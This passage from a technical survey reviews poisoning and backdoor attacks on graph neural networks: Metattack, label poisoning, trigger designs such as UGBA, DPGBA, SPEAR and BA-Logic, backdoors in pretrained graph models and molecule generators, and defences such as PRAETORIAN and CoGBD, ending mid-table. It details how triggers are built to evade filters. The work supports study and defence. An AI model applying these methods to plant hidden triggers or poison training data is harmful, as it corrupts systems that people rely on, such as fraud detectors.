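The first term in the square brackets is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, which is all that an evasion attacker needs. The second term is the edge's effect through the weights, and the second line builds up this effect one training step at a time. In the example with one weight, the direct effect is zero, so the full 0.25 comes through the weights. If training took a second step with the same step size, $w$ would reach 0.75 on the clean graph and the derivative would fall to 0.0625, so the result depends on how many training steps the attacker assumes.

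The attack stores one number per pair of nodes and the model's weights at every training step, which takes $O(N^2 + T|\theta|)$ memory for $N$ nodes, $T$ steps and $|\theta|$ weights. Zügner and Günnemann report a limit of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. On the arXiv graph, with 169,000 nodes, a single copy of the gradient would take about 115 GB. Zügner and Günnemann also tested a less demanding version that sums the ordinary gradients from each training step and doesn't store past weights.

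### What the first experiments showed

The table gives the error rate of a GCN retrained after each attack changed 5% of the edges. DICE, a simple method, uses the true labels of all nodes to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient with the weights treated as fixed | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
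| Metattack | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The gradient attack was almost useless when it ignored how changes to the graph affect the trained weights. When it used the full meta-gradient, the GCN did worse on Citeseer than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

Zügner and Günnemann also tested whether the damage came from the poisoned graph itself or from the weights learned on it. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and then swapped the graphs. The model trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. The model trained on the poisoned graph scored only 52%, even on the clean graph. Restoring the original graph after training would therefore not repair the model, and the owner would have to retrain it.

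Metattack works less well when the attacker knows less about the graph. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes and changed 10% of the edges, the error rate rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML but hardly changed on Citeseer. Simulating more training steps does not always make the attack stronger. With 10 steps instead of 100, the attack on a GCN was stronger on Cora-ML (29.7% error) and weaker on the other two graphs.

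Allowing feature changes as well as edge changes did not strengthen the attack in these tests. Zügner and Günnemann let the attack on Citeseer change either an edge or a binary feature at each step, whichever had the higher score. With a budget of 10%, the error rate was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when the attack could change only edges. They suggest that a feature change should count less against the budget than an edge change, since it probably does less damage.

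About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were edge insertions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. DICE also adds such edges but did far less damage, so Zügner and Günnemann left open what made Metattack's edges so harmful.

### Where the harmful edges go

*Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined where Metattack changes a graph. The experiment used 10% of Cora's nodes for training and let the attack change 10% of the edges. Of the 505 changes, 60 were between two training nodes and 442 were between a training node and another node. Only three were between two non-training nodes, although about 81% of the original edges connect such pairs.

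The pattern depends on the size of the training set. In the table, density is the share of the attack's changes that fall in a region divided by the share of the original edges in that region. A density of 1 means that the region's share of the changes matches its share of the edges. The projected gradient attack, from Xu and colleagues, treats the weights as fixed.

| Nodes used for training | Density among training nodes | Density among other nodes | Accuracy, no attack | After projected gradient | After Metattack |
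|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 0.007 | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 87.2% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 8.9 | 93.7% | 93.5% | 79.4% |

Metattack concentrates on the smaller group and does the least damage when the groups are about equal. The projected gradient attack always concentrates on the training nodes and has almost no effect when they make up most of the graph.

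Li and colleagues explain this as a distribution shift between training and test nodes. A GNN learns which averaged neighbourhoods go with which class. If the attacker alters the neighbourhoods of the training nodes but not the test nodes, the model learns a rule that doesn't fit the test nodes. Altering both in the same way partly cancels the effect, which is why DICE does so little damage.

Adding a fixed number of edges within a smaller group of nodes changes each node's neighbourhood more. Suppose every node has $k$ neighbours, a fraction $t$ of the nodes is in the training set, and the attacker adds a fraction $\Delta$ of the existing number of edges, all between training nodes. Each training node then gains $\Delta k / t$ neighbours on average. With $k = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, this is two extra neighbours if 10% of nodes are in the training set, but only 0.4 if half of them are. Li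 and colleagues prove that the shift grows as $t$ shrinks, for graphs with two classes, equal degrees and normally distributed features. Under similar assumptions and a few further conditions, they prove that adding edges between classes causes a larger shift than deleting edges within them, which fits Metattack's tendency to add edges rather than delete them.

They also tested the explanation by making the edges between training nodes and other nodes one-way. The attack became stronger than the original when only the training nodes received messages over these edges, and much weaker when only the other nodes did.

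However, location can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker also has to choose the right nodes within the right region. In one variant of Metattack, Li and colleagues used the loss on the training nodes and compared the full meta-gradient with a gradient that ignored how the weights depend on the graph. The full version made 73 changes between training nodes and 432 between training nodes and others, while the other version made 74 and 431. Yet the full version lowered accuracy to 73.4%, and the other only to 79.9%.

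Li and colleagues tested a simple rule that connects random nodes of different classes with below-average degrees, concentrating on the smaller of the training and test sets. On Citeseer, it did about as much damage as Metattack and took 0.12 seconds instead of 271. It also ran on the arXiv graph, where Metattack ran out of memory, so Metattack's memory limit doesn't make large graphs safe.

The attacker needs to know which nodes have labels, so a payment company could make this kind of attack harder by keeping secret which accounts its experts have reviewed. Defenders can also concentrate on the training nodes. GNNGuard, a defence that filters edges between dissimilar nodes, kept 74.9% accuracy on the poisoned Cora graph when applied everywhere and 78.5% when applied only around training nodes. An attacker who knew about this defence could move some changes away from the training nodes,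 but Li and colleagues didn't test that case.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) treats the same unevenness as a bias in Metattack that a better objective should correct. The two views are compatible, since concentrating on training nodes can work well on average and still miss useful changes elsewhere.

### False labels

An attacker may find it easier to falsify labels than edges. Companies often collect labels from crowd workers or automated processes, and nobody can check a node's label at a glance as they could a photo's. In the example with one weight, suppose the attacker changes only the training label, from 1 to −1. Training then gives $w = -0.5$, and the loss on the test node rises from 0.125 to 1.125. The poisoned edge could only raise it to 0.5, because it kept the model from learning anything from the training node, whereas the false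 label gives the weight the wrong sign.

Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, tried every possible label change on a tiny version of Cora-ML. The worst single change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. An effect this large is likely only when labels are very scarce, but graphs often have few labels, and message passing spreads each label's influence to many other nodes.

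Larger graphs have too many combinations to try, so Lingam and colleagues replace the GNN with a linear model trained by least squares. Its predictions for the test nodes are

$$\hat Y_{\text{test}} = K H,$$

where $H$ holds the training labels and $K$ depends only on the graph and features. Training is now a single multiplication, so the two-level problem becomes a one-level problem. Suppose a test node's score is $0.6y_1 + 0.3y_2$, where each label is 1 or −1 and both are really 1. The score is 0.9. Changing $y_2$ lowers it to 0.3, but changing $y_1$ lowers it to −0.3 and flips the prediction. With many test nodes and classes, the attacker has to solve an integer programme, and Lingam and colleagues prove that it can be solved exactly and efficiently. The solution is optimal for the linear model but not necessarily for the GNN that the owner trains.

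Lingam and colleagues' attacks were up to 8% stronger than the best earlier attack, but they also found that earlier papers had overstated the threat. Those papers usually tested models with default settings and used training sets with the same number of labels for every class. When Lingam and colleagues tuned the models, an attack called MG did no better than random label changes at budgets of 5% and 15%. Correcting all the problems they identified made another attack, LafAK, about 9% weaker on Cora-ML. One of the corrections helped the attacker by no longer letting the defender tune the model on a separate set of clean labels, which a defender with poisoned data would be unlikely to have.

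Attacks that swapped labels only between two classes often did more damage than attacks that could use any class. Random changes across many classes probably partly cancel out, whereas changes between two classes all affect the same decision boundary.

Label poisoning still gets much less attention than structure poisoning. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) point out in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* that most defences assume random mistakes, while an attacker picks the labels that do the most harm. Their method repeatedly finds the training nodes whose labels fit worst with their neighbours, gives them the most damaging labels, and trains the model on the result. It outperformed earlier defences on several datasets, but it relies on homophily to find suspicious labels, so it may work less well in networks where fraudsters mostly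 deal with honest users. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* how to prove, for some predictions, that no attack within a given budget of false labels and edges would succeed.

### When language models supply the features

Most of these experiments used simple features, such as which words occur in a paper. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests whether richer features from language models make poisoning harder. It combines eight ways of producing features with three GNNs to make 24 victim models, then attacks them with six structural and three textual methods. One of its four datasets consists of computer science papers from 2023 onward, which most of the language models are unlikely to have seen in training.

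The table shows a GCN's accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. The figure in brackets is the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost as a percentage of the accuracy without an attack. TAPE has GPT-3.5 explain each text and then encodes the text and the explanation with a smaller language model. In the last three rows, language models encode the texts directly.

| Features | Cora | PubMed | Amazon products | Papers from 2023 on |
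|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts or simple word vectors | 74.6% (7.9) | 74.1% (14.0) | 63.8% (3.3) | 51.0% (11.6) |
| TAPE | 78.0% (4.6) | 84.9% (8.8) | 84.3% (1.8) | 71.3% (4.2) |
| E5-Large | 80.6% (4.5) | 84.7% (9.0) | 83.2% (2.0) | 70.0% (4.2) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4% (5.2) | 73.1% (16.9) | 81.8% (2.3) | 64.8% (9.4) |
| ModernBert | 72.4% (6.9) | 83.6% (7.5) | 82.1% (1.9) | 66.3% (5.7) |

Richer features usually helped, but not always. On PubMed, LLaMA-2 had lower accuracy and a larger relative drop than the simple features. On Cora, ModernBert had a smaller relative drop than the simple features but also lower accuracy, perhaps because the dataset is too small for fine-tuning a large encoder.

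Much of the advantage also existed before the attack. On the Amazon graph, TAPE led the simple features by 19.9 points on clean data and 20.5 after Metattack. On the newer papers, its lead grew from 16.8 to 20.3 points, which is better evidence of robustness. Language-model features separate the classes more clearly, so a node's own text can probably make up for some misleading neighbours. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, was also the most robust of the three GNNs under structural attack. With TAPE's features on PubMed, its accuracy fell by only 0.4%.

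Targeted attacks gave similar results. With five changes per target on Cora, Nettack left a GCN with 58.2% accuracy with the simple features and 67.6% with the best language-model features. All targets had more than ten neighbours, so these figures don't cover the low-degree nodes that are usually easiest to attack.

The textual attacks generally did less damage than changing edges. Paraphrasing the training texts, the strongest of the three methods, lowered the accuracy of a GCN with simple features by 0.6% on Cora and 7.9% on the newer papers. However, these methods were designed to fool language models, and an attack worded to mislead the retrained GNN might do more damage.

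Richer features can also make a model more vulnerable to changes in the text. On PubMed, paraphrasing texts in addition to Metattack's edge changes lowered the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large features from 84.7% to 77.1%, while a GCN with simple features fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. The model with richer features was still more accurate, but its lead shrank from 10.6 points to 3.7.

The same features can help a defender find poisoned edges. Deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar E5-Large features raised accuracy on the poisoned PubMed graph from 84.7% to 94.0%. This is slightly above the roughly 93% the GCN reached on the clean graph without filtering. But the attacker in these tests knew neither the victim's features nor the filter. An attacker who used the same language model as a surrogate could look for edges that pass the filter, although this would take much more computing power.

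## Backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger

After an attack like Metattack, the owner can see that the retrained model has become less accurate. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until someone attaches the trigger to an input.

### Planting and activation

The attacker plants a backdoor by attaching a trigger, usually a few new nodes, to some training nodes and changing those nodes' labels to a chosen target class. The model's owner then trains it on this data. The attacker later activates the backdoor by attaching the trigger to another node, which the model assigns to the target class.

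Suppose a fraud detector averages an account's features with those of its neighbours, takes a weighted sum of the result, and calls the account honest if the sum is positive. Honest accounts have features (1, 0), fraudulent ones have (−1, 0), and the weights are (1, 0). The attacker links a new account with features (0, 4) to several otherwise unconnected fraudulent accounts and gets them labeled honest. Each now has average features (−0.5, 2) and a score of −0.5, which contradicts its false label. Training can fit the label by raising the second weight to 0.5, which lifts the score to 0.5. Ordinary accounts keep the same scores because their second feature is zero, but a fraudulent account can now pass as honest by linking to an account with features (0, 4).

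The attacker usually knows the training graph but not the victim model, and so designs the trigger on a surrogate $f$. Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, describe the goal as minimising two losses together, here in slightly different notation:

$$\sum_{v \in B} \mathcal{L}\big(f(v + g_v),\, y_t\big) + \sum_{u \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(f(u),\, y_u\big).$$

$B$ is the set of poisoned training nodes, $g_v$ the trigger attached to node $v$, $y_t$ the target class and $C$ the set of clean nodes. The second sum keeps the model accurate on clean nodes, which is the aim that the general formula for tampering leaves out. (An owner can plant a backdoor in the same way as a watermark, to help prove ownership of a copied model.)

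The attack success rate is the share of triggered nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. It means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, since a useless model that put every node in the target class would score 100%. Defences also need to be judged on clean accuracy. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tested a defence that removes outlying nodes from the training graph. On the arXiv dataset, it cut one attack's success rate from 93.7% to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 38.9%.

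### How triggers became harder to filter out

Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced the first design, SBA, in 2021. It attaches a small random subgraph with random features as the trigger. The attack often fails because it uses the same trigger for every node, regardless of the node's features or neighbours.

GTA, published by Xi and colleagues in the same year, trains a generator that produces a different trigger for each node. The training optimizes only for attack success, so the trigger nodes can look very unusual.

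UGBA (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) penalizes trigger nodes that differ from the node they attach to. It also uses clustering to choose representative nodes to poison, so a small budget covers more of the graph. DPGBA (2024) trains its trigger generator against a second network trained to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones, which pushes the triggers toward the normal range of the data.

Yang and colleagues tested all four on arXiv with three-node triggers on 565 training nodes, about 0.4% of the training graph. The table shows the attack success rate on new nodes without a defence and with two simple filters.

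| Attack | No defence | Delete edges between dissimilar nodes | Remove outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 47.3% | 0.5% | 24.2% |
| GTA | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 90.9% | 94.0% |

UGBA gets past the similarity filter that stops GTA, and DPGBA gets past the outlier filter that stops UGBA. The pattern is less consistent on small graphs. On Cora, for example, GTA still had a success rate of 98.5% after outliers were removed.

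The result for DPGBA and the similarity filter is also in doubt. Pan and colleagues found that a filter of this kind cut DPGBA's success rate on arXiv to 0.2%. They measured a cosine similarity of only 0.09 between DPGBA trigger nodes and the average of their neighbours, compared with 0.80 for UGBA trigger nodes and 0.83 for ordinary nodes. A DPGBA trigger node can therefore look normal for the dataset but out of place next to its neighbours. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues applied the filters only during training, although an owner could also use them on new inputs.

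SPEAR (2025) writes the trigger into a few of a node's own influential features, ten out of 500 on PubMed, without adding nodes or edges. Because no edge carries the trigger, SPEAR defeats RIGBD, a defence that drops random edges and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply. On the arXiv dataset, SPEAR's success rate was 96.6% both with and without RIGBD.

### Planting a backdoor outside the owner's data

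An attacker may not need access to the owner's training data. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who releases a pre-trained graph model that contains a backdoor. Training such a model is expensive, so other people download it and adapt it to their own tasks, and their versions inherit the backdoor. Some users keep the downloaded weights frozen and train only a small added input called a prompt. According to *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025), freezing the weights makes a backdoor harder to plant, but an attack called TGPA overcomes this by targeting the prompt.

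*BadGCL* (2026) studies models that keep learning from new graph data, as a fraud detector might. Its attack also learns which nodes inside the trigger to connect, using a probability for each possible edge. A penalty keeps the average probability close to a chosen density. The attacker then keeps the edges with probabilities above 0.5.

### When the attacker cannot change labels

In many companies, experts label the data and store the labels on protected systems. A clean-label attacker can't change these labels and can only attach triggers to training nodes that already belong to the target class.

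In the fraud example, the attacker would have to link the new account to honest accounts that the experts had correctly labeled. Their average would be (0.5, 2), and the original weights already give a score of 0.5. Because the prediction is right, training does little to raise the second weight, and the model may never learn the trigger.

In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027; posted March 2026) tested older attacks under this restriction. On PubMed, with 100 poisoned nodes, GTA succeeded on 38.4% of nodes, DPGBA on 64.2% and UGBA on 71.1%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes raised none of these rates by more than half a percentage point. For each poisoned node in Cora, they also used an explanation tool to find the three nodes that mattered most to the model's prediction. Trigger nodes made up only 21.0% of these for GTA and 42.4%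 for UGBA.

They support this diagnosis with a theorem that bounds the chance of a successful attack when trigger nodes make up less than half of the important neighbours. However, the bound is very loose. With three important neighbours and UGBA's share of 42.4%, it is at least about 97%, whatever the features and weights.

Their own attack, BA-Logic, makes the trigger important to the model's prediction.

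1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and score every training node $v$ in the target class by its uncertainty, $U(v) = (1 - p_t) - \sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $p_t$ that of the target class. Choose the nodes with the highest scores.
2. Use a small neural network to generate a trigger's features and edges from the features of the node it will attach to.
3. Train a surrogate GNN for a few steps on the poisoned graph.
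4. Update the generator so that the surrogate predicts the target class, the trigger resembles its node, and the trigger nodes matter more than the clean ones. Repeat from step 2.

Step 1 selects nodes that the model can't easily classify from their own features and neighbours. With three classes and the target class listed first, a node with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.49, while one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1.69. Training on the second node is more likely to make the model rely on the trigger.

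For step 4, the attack measures the importance $S_j$ of node $j$ by how strongly the target-class score responds to a small change in that node's features. The extra loss for each node is

$$\max\Big(0,\; T - \Big(\sum_{g \in \text{trigger}} S_g - \sum_{c \in \text{clean}} S_c\Big)\Big).$$

It reaches zero once the trigger's total importance exceeds that of the clean nodes by the margin $T$. Without this limit, the gradients could grow indefinitely and damage the model.

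BA-Logic succeeded against a GCN on 96.8% to nearly 100% of nodes across Cora, PubMed, Flickr and arXiv, while the best older attack reached 68% to 71%. The backdoored model's clean accuracy on Cora was 83.6%, compared with 83.8% for a model trained on clean data. The attack succeeded on 99% of nodes in the heterophilic graphs Squirrel and Chameleon.

Existing defences did little against BA-Logic. On the arXiv dataset, RIGBD cut the success rate of the clean-label version of UGBA to 0.2% but left that of BA-Logic at 93.2%. Zhang and colleagues designed four defences against their own attack, each penalising the model for relying too much on a few nodes. The best of these left a success rate of 80.1%, though someone trying harder to stop the attack might find a stronger defence.

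The evidence is mixed on whether clean labels defeat the older attacks. When Yang and colleagues restricted UGBA and DPGBA to correctly labeled nodes on Cora, three-node triggers still succeeded about 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 68.3% and 59.6% for the same two attacks on a GCN. The studies split the data differently, and an attack's success may also depend on which class the attacker chooses.

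### Backdoors in graph generators

*BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) attacks a model that generates molecules from written descriptions. The attacker adds a trigger word or phrase to some training descriptions and inserts a chosen subgraph into the matching molecules. The trained model then tends to include this subgraph when the trigger appears in a request. This method is unrelated to the text-and-edge evasion attack of the same name.

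Poisoning just under 10% of the training data produced a 50% success rate, and poisoning 24% raised it above 80%. On requests without the trigger, most quality measures changed by no more than 5%. These poisoning rates are far higher than those in the node attacks, so an attacker would have to supply a substantial part of the training set. But because the altered molecules remain valid, a check that rejects only impossible structures would not catch them.

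### Looking for a trigger's influence

Two defences published in May 2026 reduced the success rates of UGBA and DPGBA to almost zero. Yang and colleagues developed PRAETORIAN, which assumes that a trigger must strongly influence the node it attaches to, either through a few trigger nodes with large individual effects or through several that work together in a distinctive pattern.

1. To measure individual influence, hide one node's features and record how much its neighbours' posteriors change.
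2. To find joint patterns, hide a node's features and have a second network reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes that resemble one another are unusually easy to reconstruct.
3. Combine the two scores, spread them along the edges, and look for the largest gap between the scores of highly ranked training nodes. Nodes above the gap are suspicious if at least five share a label.
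4. Search around these nodes for the trigger nodes, then remove both groups from the training graph and train a new model. During training, also use the original graph to penalise the model for giving the suspicious nodes the suspected target label.

In the fraud example, hiding the trigger account's features changes the fraudulent account's score from 0.5 to −0.5, so step 1 would give the trigger a high score.

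Across the four attacks and four datasets, the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 0.55%. The next best defence, GNNGuard, reduced it to 35.1%. Average clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs and 67.9% for undefended models with backdoors. The drop was much larger under GTA on Cora, from 83.6% to 76.9%, but most of this loss came from the attack, since the undefended model scored 75.9%.

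The penalty in step 4 is essential. When Yang and colleagues only removed the suspicious nodes and retrained, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average. This is probably because, as Pan and colleagues explain, a trigger that imitates the target class can mislead even a model trained on a cleaned graph. Some of the success reported for backdoors may therefore be ordinary evasion by node injection. Testing the triggers on a model trained only on clean data would separate the two effects.

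### Attacks designed against the defence

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about PRAETORIAN and used weak triggers, several target classes or a copy of the defence itself. The table shows the results.

| Attack variant | Success before → after defence | Clean accuracy before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, clean labels, one trigger node, 10 poisoned nodes | 53.7% → 18.1% | 82.8% → 83.1% |
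| The same with 40 poisoned nodes | 67.0% → 0.4% | 83.2% → 81.0% |
| UGBA, clean labels, one trigger node, 10 poisoned nodes | 92.2% → 6.8% | 81.5% → 82.9% |
| DPGBA with a full copy of the defence | 98.1% → 0.0% | 71.6% → 68.1% |
| SBA, weak triggers in training and strong ones later | 85.3% → 0.0% | 81.6% → 82.4% |
| UGBA with several target classes | 96.0% → 2.2% | 81.8% → 82.9% |

The one-node clean-label attacks are the hardest to detect. A single node can't form a pattern with others, and it has little effect on a node already in the target class. Against DPGBA with ten poisoned nodes, the defence found only 26% of the triggers. Poisoning more nodes made the triggers easier to find.

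The opposite approach got past the defence. The attacker added large triggers with very noisy features, which hide any pattern, and spread the backdoor over many training nodes. On Cora, some of these attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time after the defence, and some with high success rates reduced clean accuracy only slightly. But they required many new nodes. The tests included triggers of up to 100 nodes and up to 160 poisoned nodes, in a graph that began with 2,708. The graph's owner could probably detect such growth by checking node degrees.

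The defence requires at least five suspicious nodes to share a label, so it could also miss a backdoor planted with only four poisoned nodes. Yang and colleagues argue that a model needs repeated examples to learn a trigger, but they did not test the defence against BA-Logic, which selects its nodes to get the most effect from each example.

### Looking for a mismatch with neighbours

Pan and colleagues designed CoGBD to also stop SPEAR, which has no trigger nodes to find. CoGBD looks for nodes whose features differ from those of their neighbours, much like the homophily filters used against injected nodes. On the arXiv dataset, the average cosine similarity between a node and its neighbourhood was about 0.8 for clean nodes, 0.71 for nodes poisoned by UGBA, 0.53 for DPGBA and 0.09 for SPEAR.

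CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. A node's error is

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2,$$

where hats mark reconstructions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term is large when a node doesn't resemble its reconstructed neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of flagged nodes without labels, and trains the model to be less confident in the labels of the others.

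PRAETORIAN looks for nodes that are easy to reconstruct, whereas CoGBD looks for nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both can work because trigger nodes may resemble one another but differ from the rest of the graph. Hiding a trigger node's features tests for the resemblance, and comparing the node with normal patterns tests for the difference.

In tests by Pan and colleagues, the attacks GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR succeeded on 93% to 100% of nodes when no defence was used. The defence CoGBD cut this to below 3% in every case except SPEAR on PubMed, where it was 7.3%. On clean graphs, CoGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. It always flags 3% of nodes, so many of the flagged nodes are harmless. To account for this, it adjusts each node's influence on training according to its error. Without this adjustment, clean accuracy on arXiv under GTA fell from 65.1% to 60.5%.

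Pan and colleagues varied the trigger size and the number of poisoned nodes but didn't test an attack designed to evade CoGBD. An attacker could try to evade it by keeping both the trigger nodes and the poisoned nodes similar to their neighbours.

The two papers also report different results for RIGBD. With this defence in place on Cora, UGBA's success rate was 13.2% in tests by Pan and colleagues, who poisoned 40 nodes, and 92.5% in tests by Yang and colleagues, who poisoned ten. Yang and colleagues report that RIGBD worked with 40 poisoned nodes and failed with ten, although they also lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two tests. A defence tested only against large attacks may therefore fail against small ones.

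### Must a working trigger leave a trace?

Both defences rely on the idea that a trigger has to outweigh the node's real features and neighbours, which tends to make it detectable. The experiments support this idea, but neither paper proves that every effective trigger is detectable.

Yang and colleagues prove a narrower result about a trigger's total effect on the model's scores, which they split into the sum of its nodes' individual effects and a remainder that appears only when the nodes act together. Suppose two trigger nodes raise the target-class score by 0.1 and 0.2 separately but by 1.0 together. Then the individual part is 0.3 and the joint part is 0.7. If the total effect has size $\Theta$, at least one part must have size $\Theta/2$ or more, since two smaller parts could not add up to $\Theta$.

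This is true of any trigger with a large effect, but PRAETORIAN's scores may not reveal the trigger. Yang and colleagues prove links between the effects and the scores only under restrictive conditions, such as a trigger with no joint effect. Even then, harmless nodes might score just as highly. In 40 experimental runs, the correlation between the scores and the exact effects averaged 0.66 for individual influence and 0.61 for joint influence.

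Pan and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that any effective backdoor lowers the average similarity between poisoned nodes and their neighbours. But for triggers made of new nodes, the proof assumes that the attack lowers this similarity, which is almost the conclusion. For feature triggers, it assumes that moving a node toward the target class moves it away from its neighbours. That is doubtful for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned nodes already belong to the target class and many of their neighbours may too. The measured gap can also be small. On Flickr, similarity was 0.310 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR and 0.320 for clean nodes. An owner who needs a guarantee would have to use a certificate, which covers every attack within a stated budget.

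## How tampering attacks fare in fair tests and against defences

Most of the success rates so far come from studies that chose their own targets, budgets and victim models. These choices can greatly change a result, as the conflicting error rates for the injection attack TDGIA showed. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that runs seven attacks under the same conditions on six graphs. It took 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them to find good settings for the models.

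### The protocol

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, train the victim model with many combinations of settings and keep the combination that does best on the validation nodes. Tune the attacker's surrogate in the same way.
3. Train the chosen model. Among the test nodes it classifies correctly, pick 50 targets: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest degree, ten with the highest margin, ten with the lowest margin, and ten at random.
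4. Attack each target separately by changing one to five edges, and check whether the trained model now gets it wrong (evasion).
5. Retrain the model on the changed graph with the same settings and check again (poisoning). Restore the graph before the next target.

The whole procedure runs three times per split. On the largest graph, the arXiv citation graph (OGB-ARXIV), there was only one split.

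Many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings, but tuning the attacked model changed the misclassification rate by 5.2 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −16.4 to +19.1 points. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to attack. Choosing some target nodes by degree lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 points on average, and by 15.0 points on PubMed.

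### Evasion against poisoning

With one changed edge, Nettack misled the undefended models on 27.76% of targets as an evasion attack and 32.48% as a poisoning attack, averaged over Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The difference is 4.72 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms, although Ngo and colleagues call it a relative increase of 4.72%. The increase came entirely from the two smaller graphs, Cora and Citeseer. The rate rose from 26.06% to 34.79% on Citeseer but fell slightly on PubMed, from 31.03% to 30.09%.

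Retraining could also raise the rate without an attack. Ten of the 50 targets are nodes that the model only just classified correctly, and the retrained model might misclassify some of them even on the clean graph. Retraining on the clean graph as a control would separate this effect from the attack's.

No attack was best in every test. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, had the highest evasion rates against GCNs on Cora and Citeseer at every budget, but not against other types of GNN. With budgets of two to five edges, Nettack did best in 36 of 48 evasion tests on the homophilic graphs. GraphSAGE was the hardest undefended model to mislead, although Nettack still succeeded against it on an average of 44.8% of targets over the five budgets.

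### A nearly random attack

Ngo and colleagues also designed a simple attack, L¹D-RND, as a baseline. For each change, it adds or removes an edge at the target with equal probability.

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours and connects the target to the one with the highest degree.
- To remove an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, it adds up the absolute feature values of that neighbour and everything connected to it, and it cuts the edge to the neighbour with the largest total.

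The attack uses no labels, gradients or surrogate model. It took 1.8 seconds to attack 50 targets on PubMed with one edge each, compared with about seven minutes for Nettack and more than an hour for the projected gradient attack.

L¹D-RND was on average the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models on the homophilic graphs. With one edge, it misled a GCN on 13.2% of Cora targets, compared with 29.6% for Nettack. The GCN's normalisation gives less weight to a neighbour with many connections, which probably limits the damage. Against PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating messages, L¹D-RND had the highest one-edge evasion rate on all three graphs.

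The nearly random attack did surprisingly well against models with defences, with the highest rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against a defence called GRAND, it was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the gains of several more complex attacks are questionable. But those attacks had computed their changes on an undefended surrogate model rather than the defended model they were tested against. When a nearly random attack beats an optimised one, the optimised attack has probably missed the defence's weak points, and the defence may be weaker than either result suggests.

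### High-degree nodes

In the poisoning tests on homophilic graphs, the seven attacks misled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. For Nettack, PR-BCD and a simple gradient attack called FGA, the evasion rate on Cora fell from 88% for nodes with one neighbour to 61% for those with five, 31% for those with ten and 6% for those with 14. The decline was uneven (the rate was 47% for nodes with 12 neighbours), perhaps because Cora has few such nodes.

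Ngo and colleagues argue that tests which ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are, because nodes in many real networks have far more neighbours than papers in Cora. This is true for an attacker who can change a fixed number of edges. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) instead limited the attacker to a percentage of the target's degree, and found that the number of edges needed to change a node's prediction was usually proportional to its degree. A well-connected account therefore takes more edge changes to attack, but is not immune. How much protection this gives depends on how much money or effort each edge takes. Fifty small payments may cost a fraudster very little, while getting fifty friend requests accepted could take months.

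### Heterophilic graphs

The ranking of the attacks changed completely on the heterophilic graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages. The table gives the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN misclassified after one edge was changed, without retraining. FGA flips the edge with the most promising gradient, and SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
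|---|---|---|---|---|
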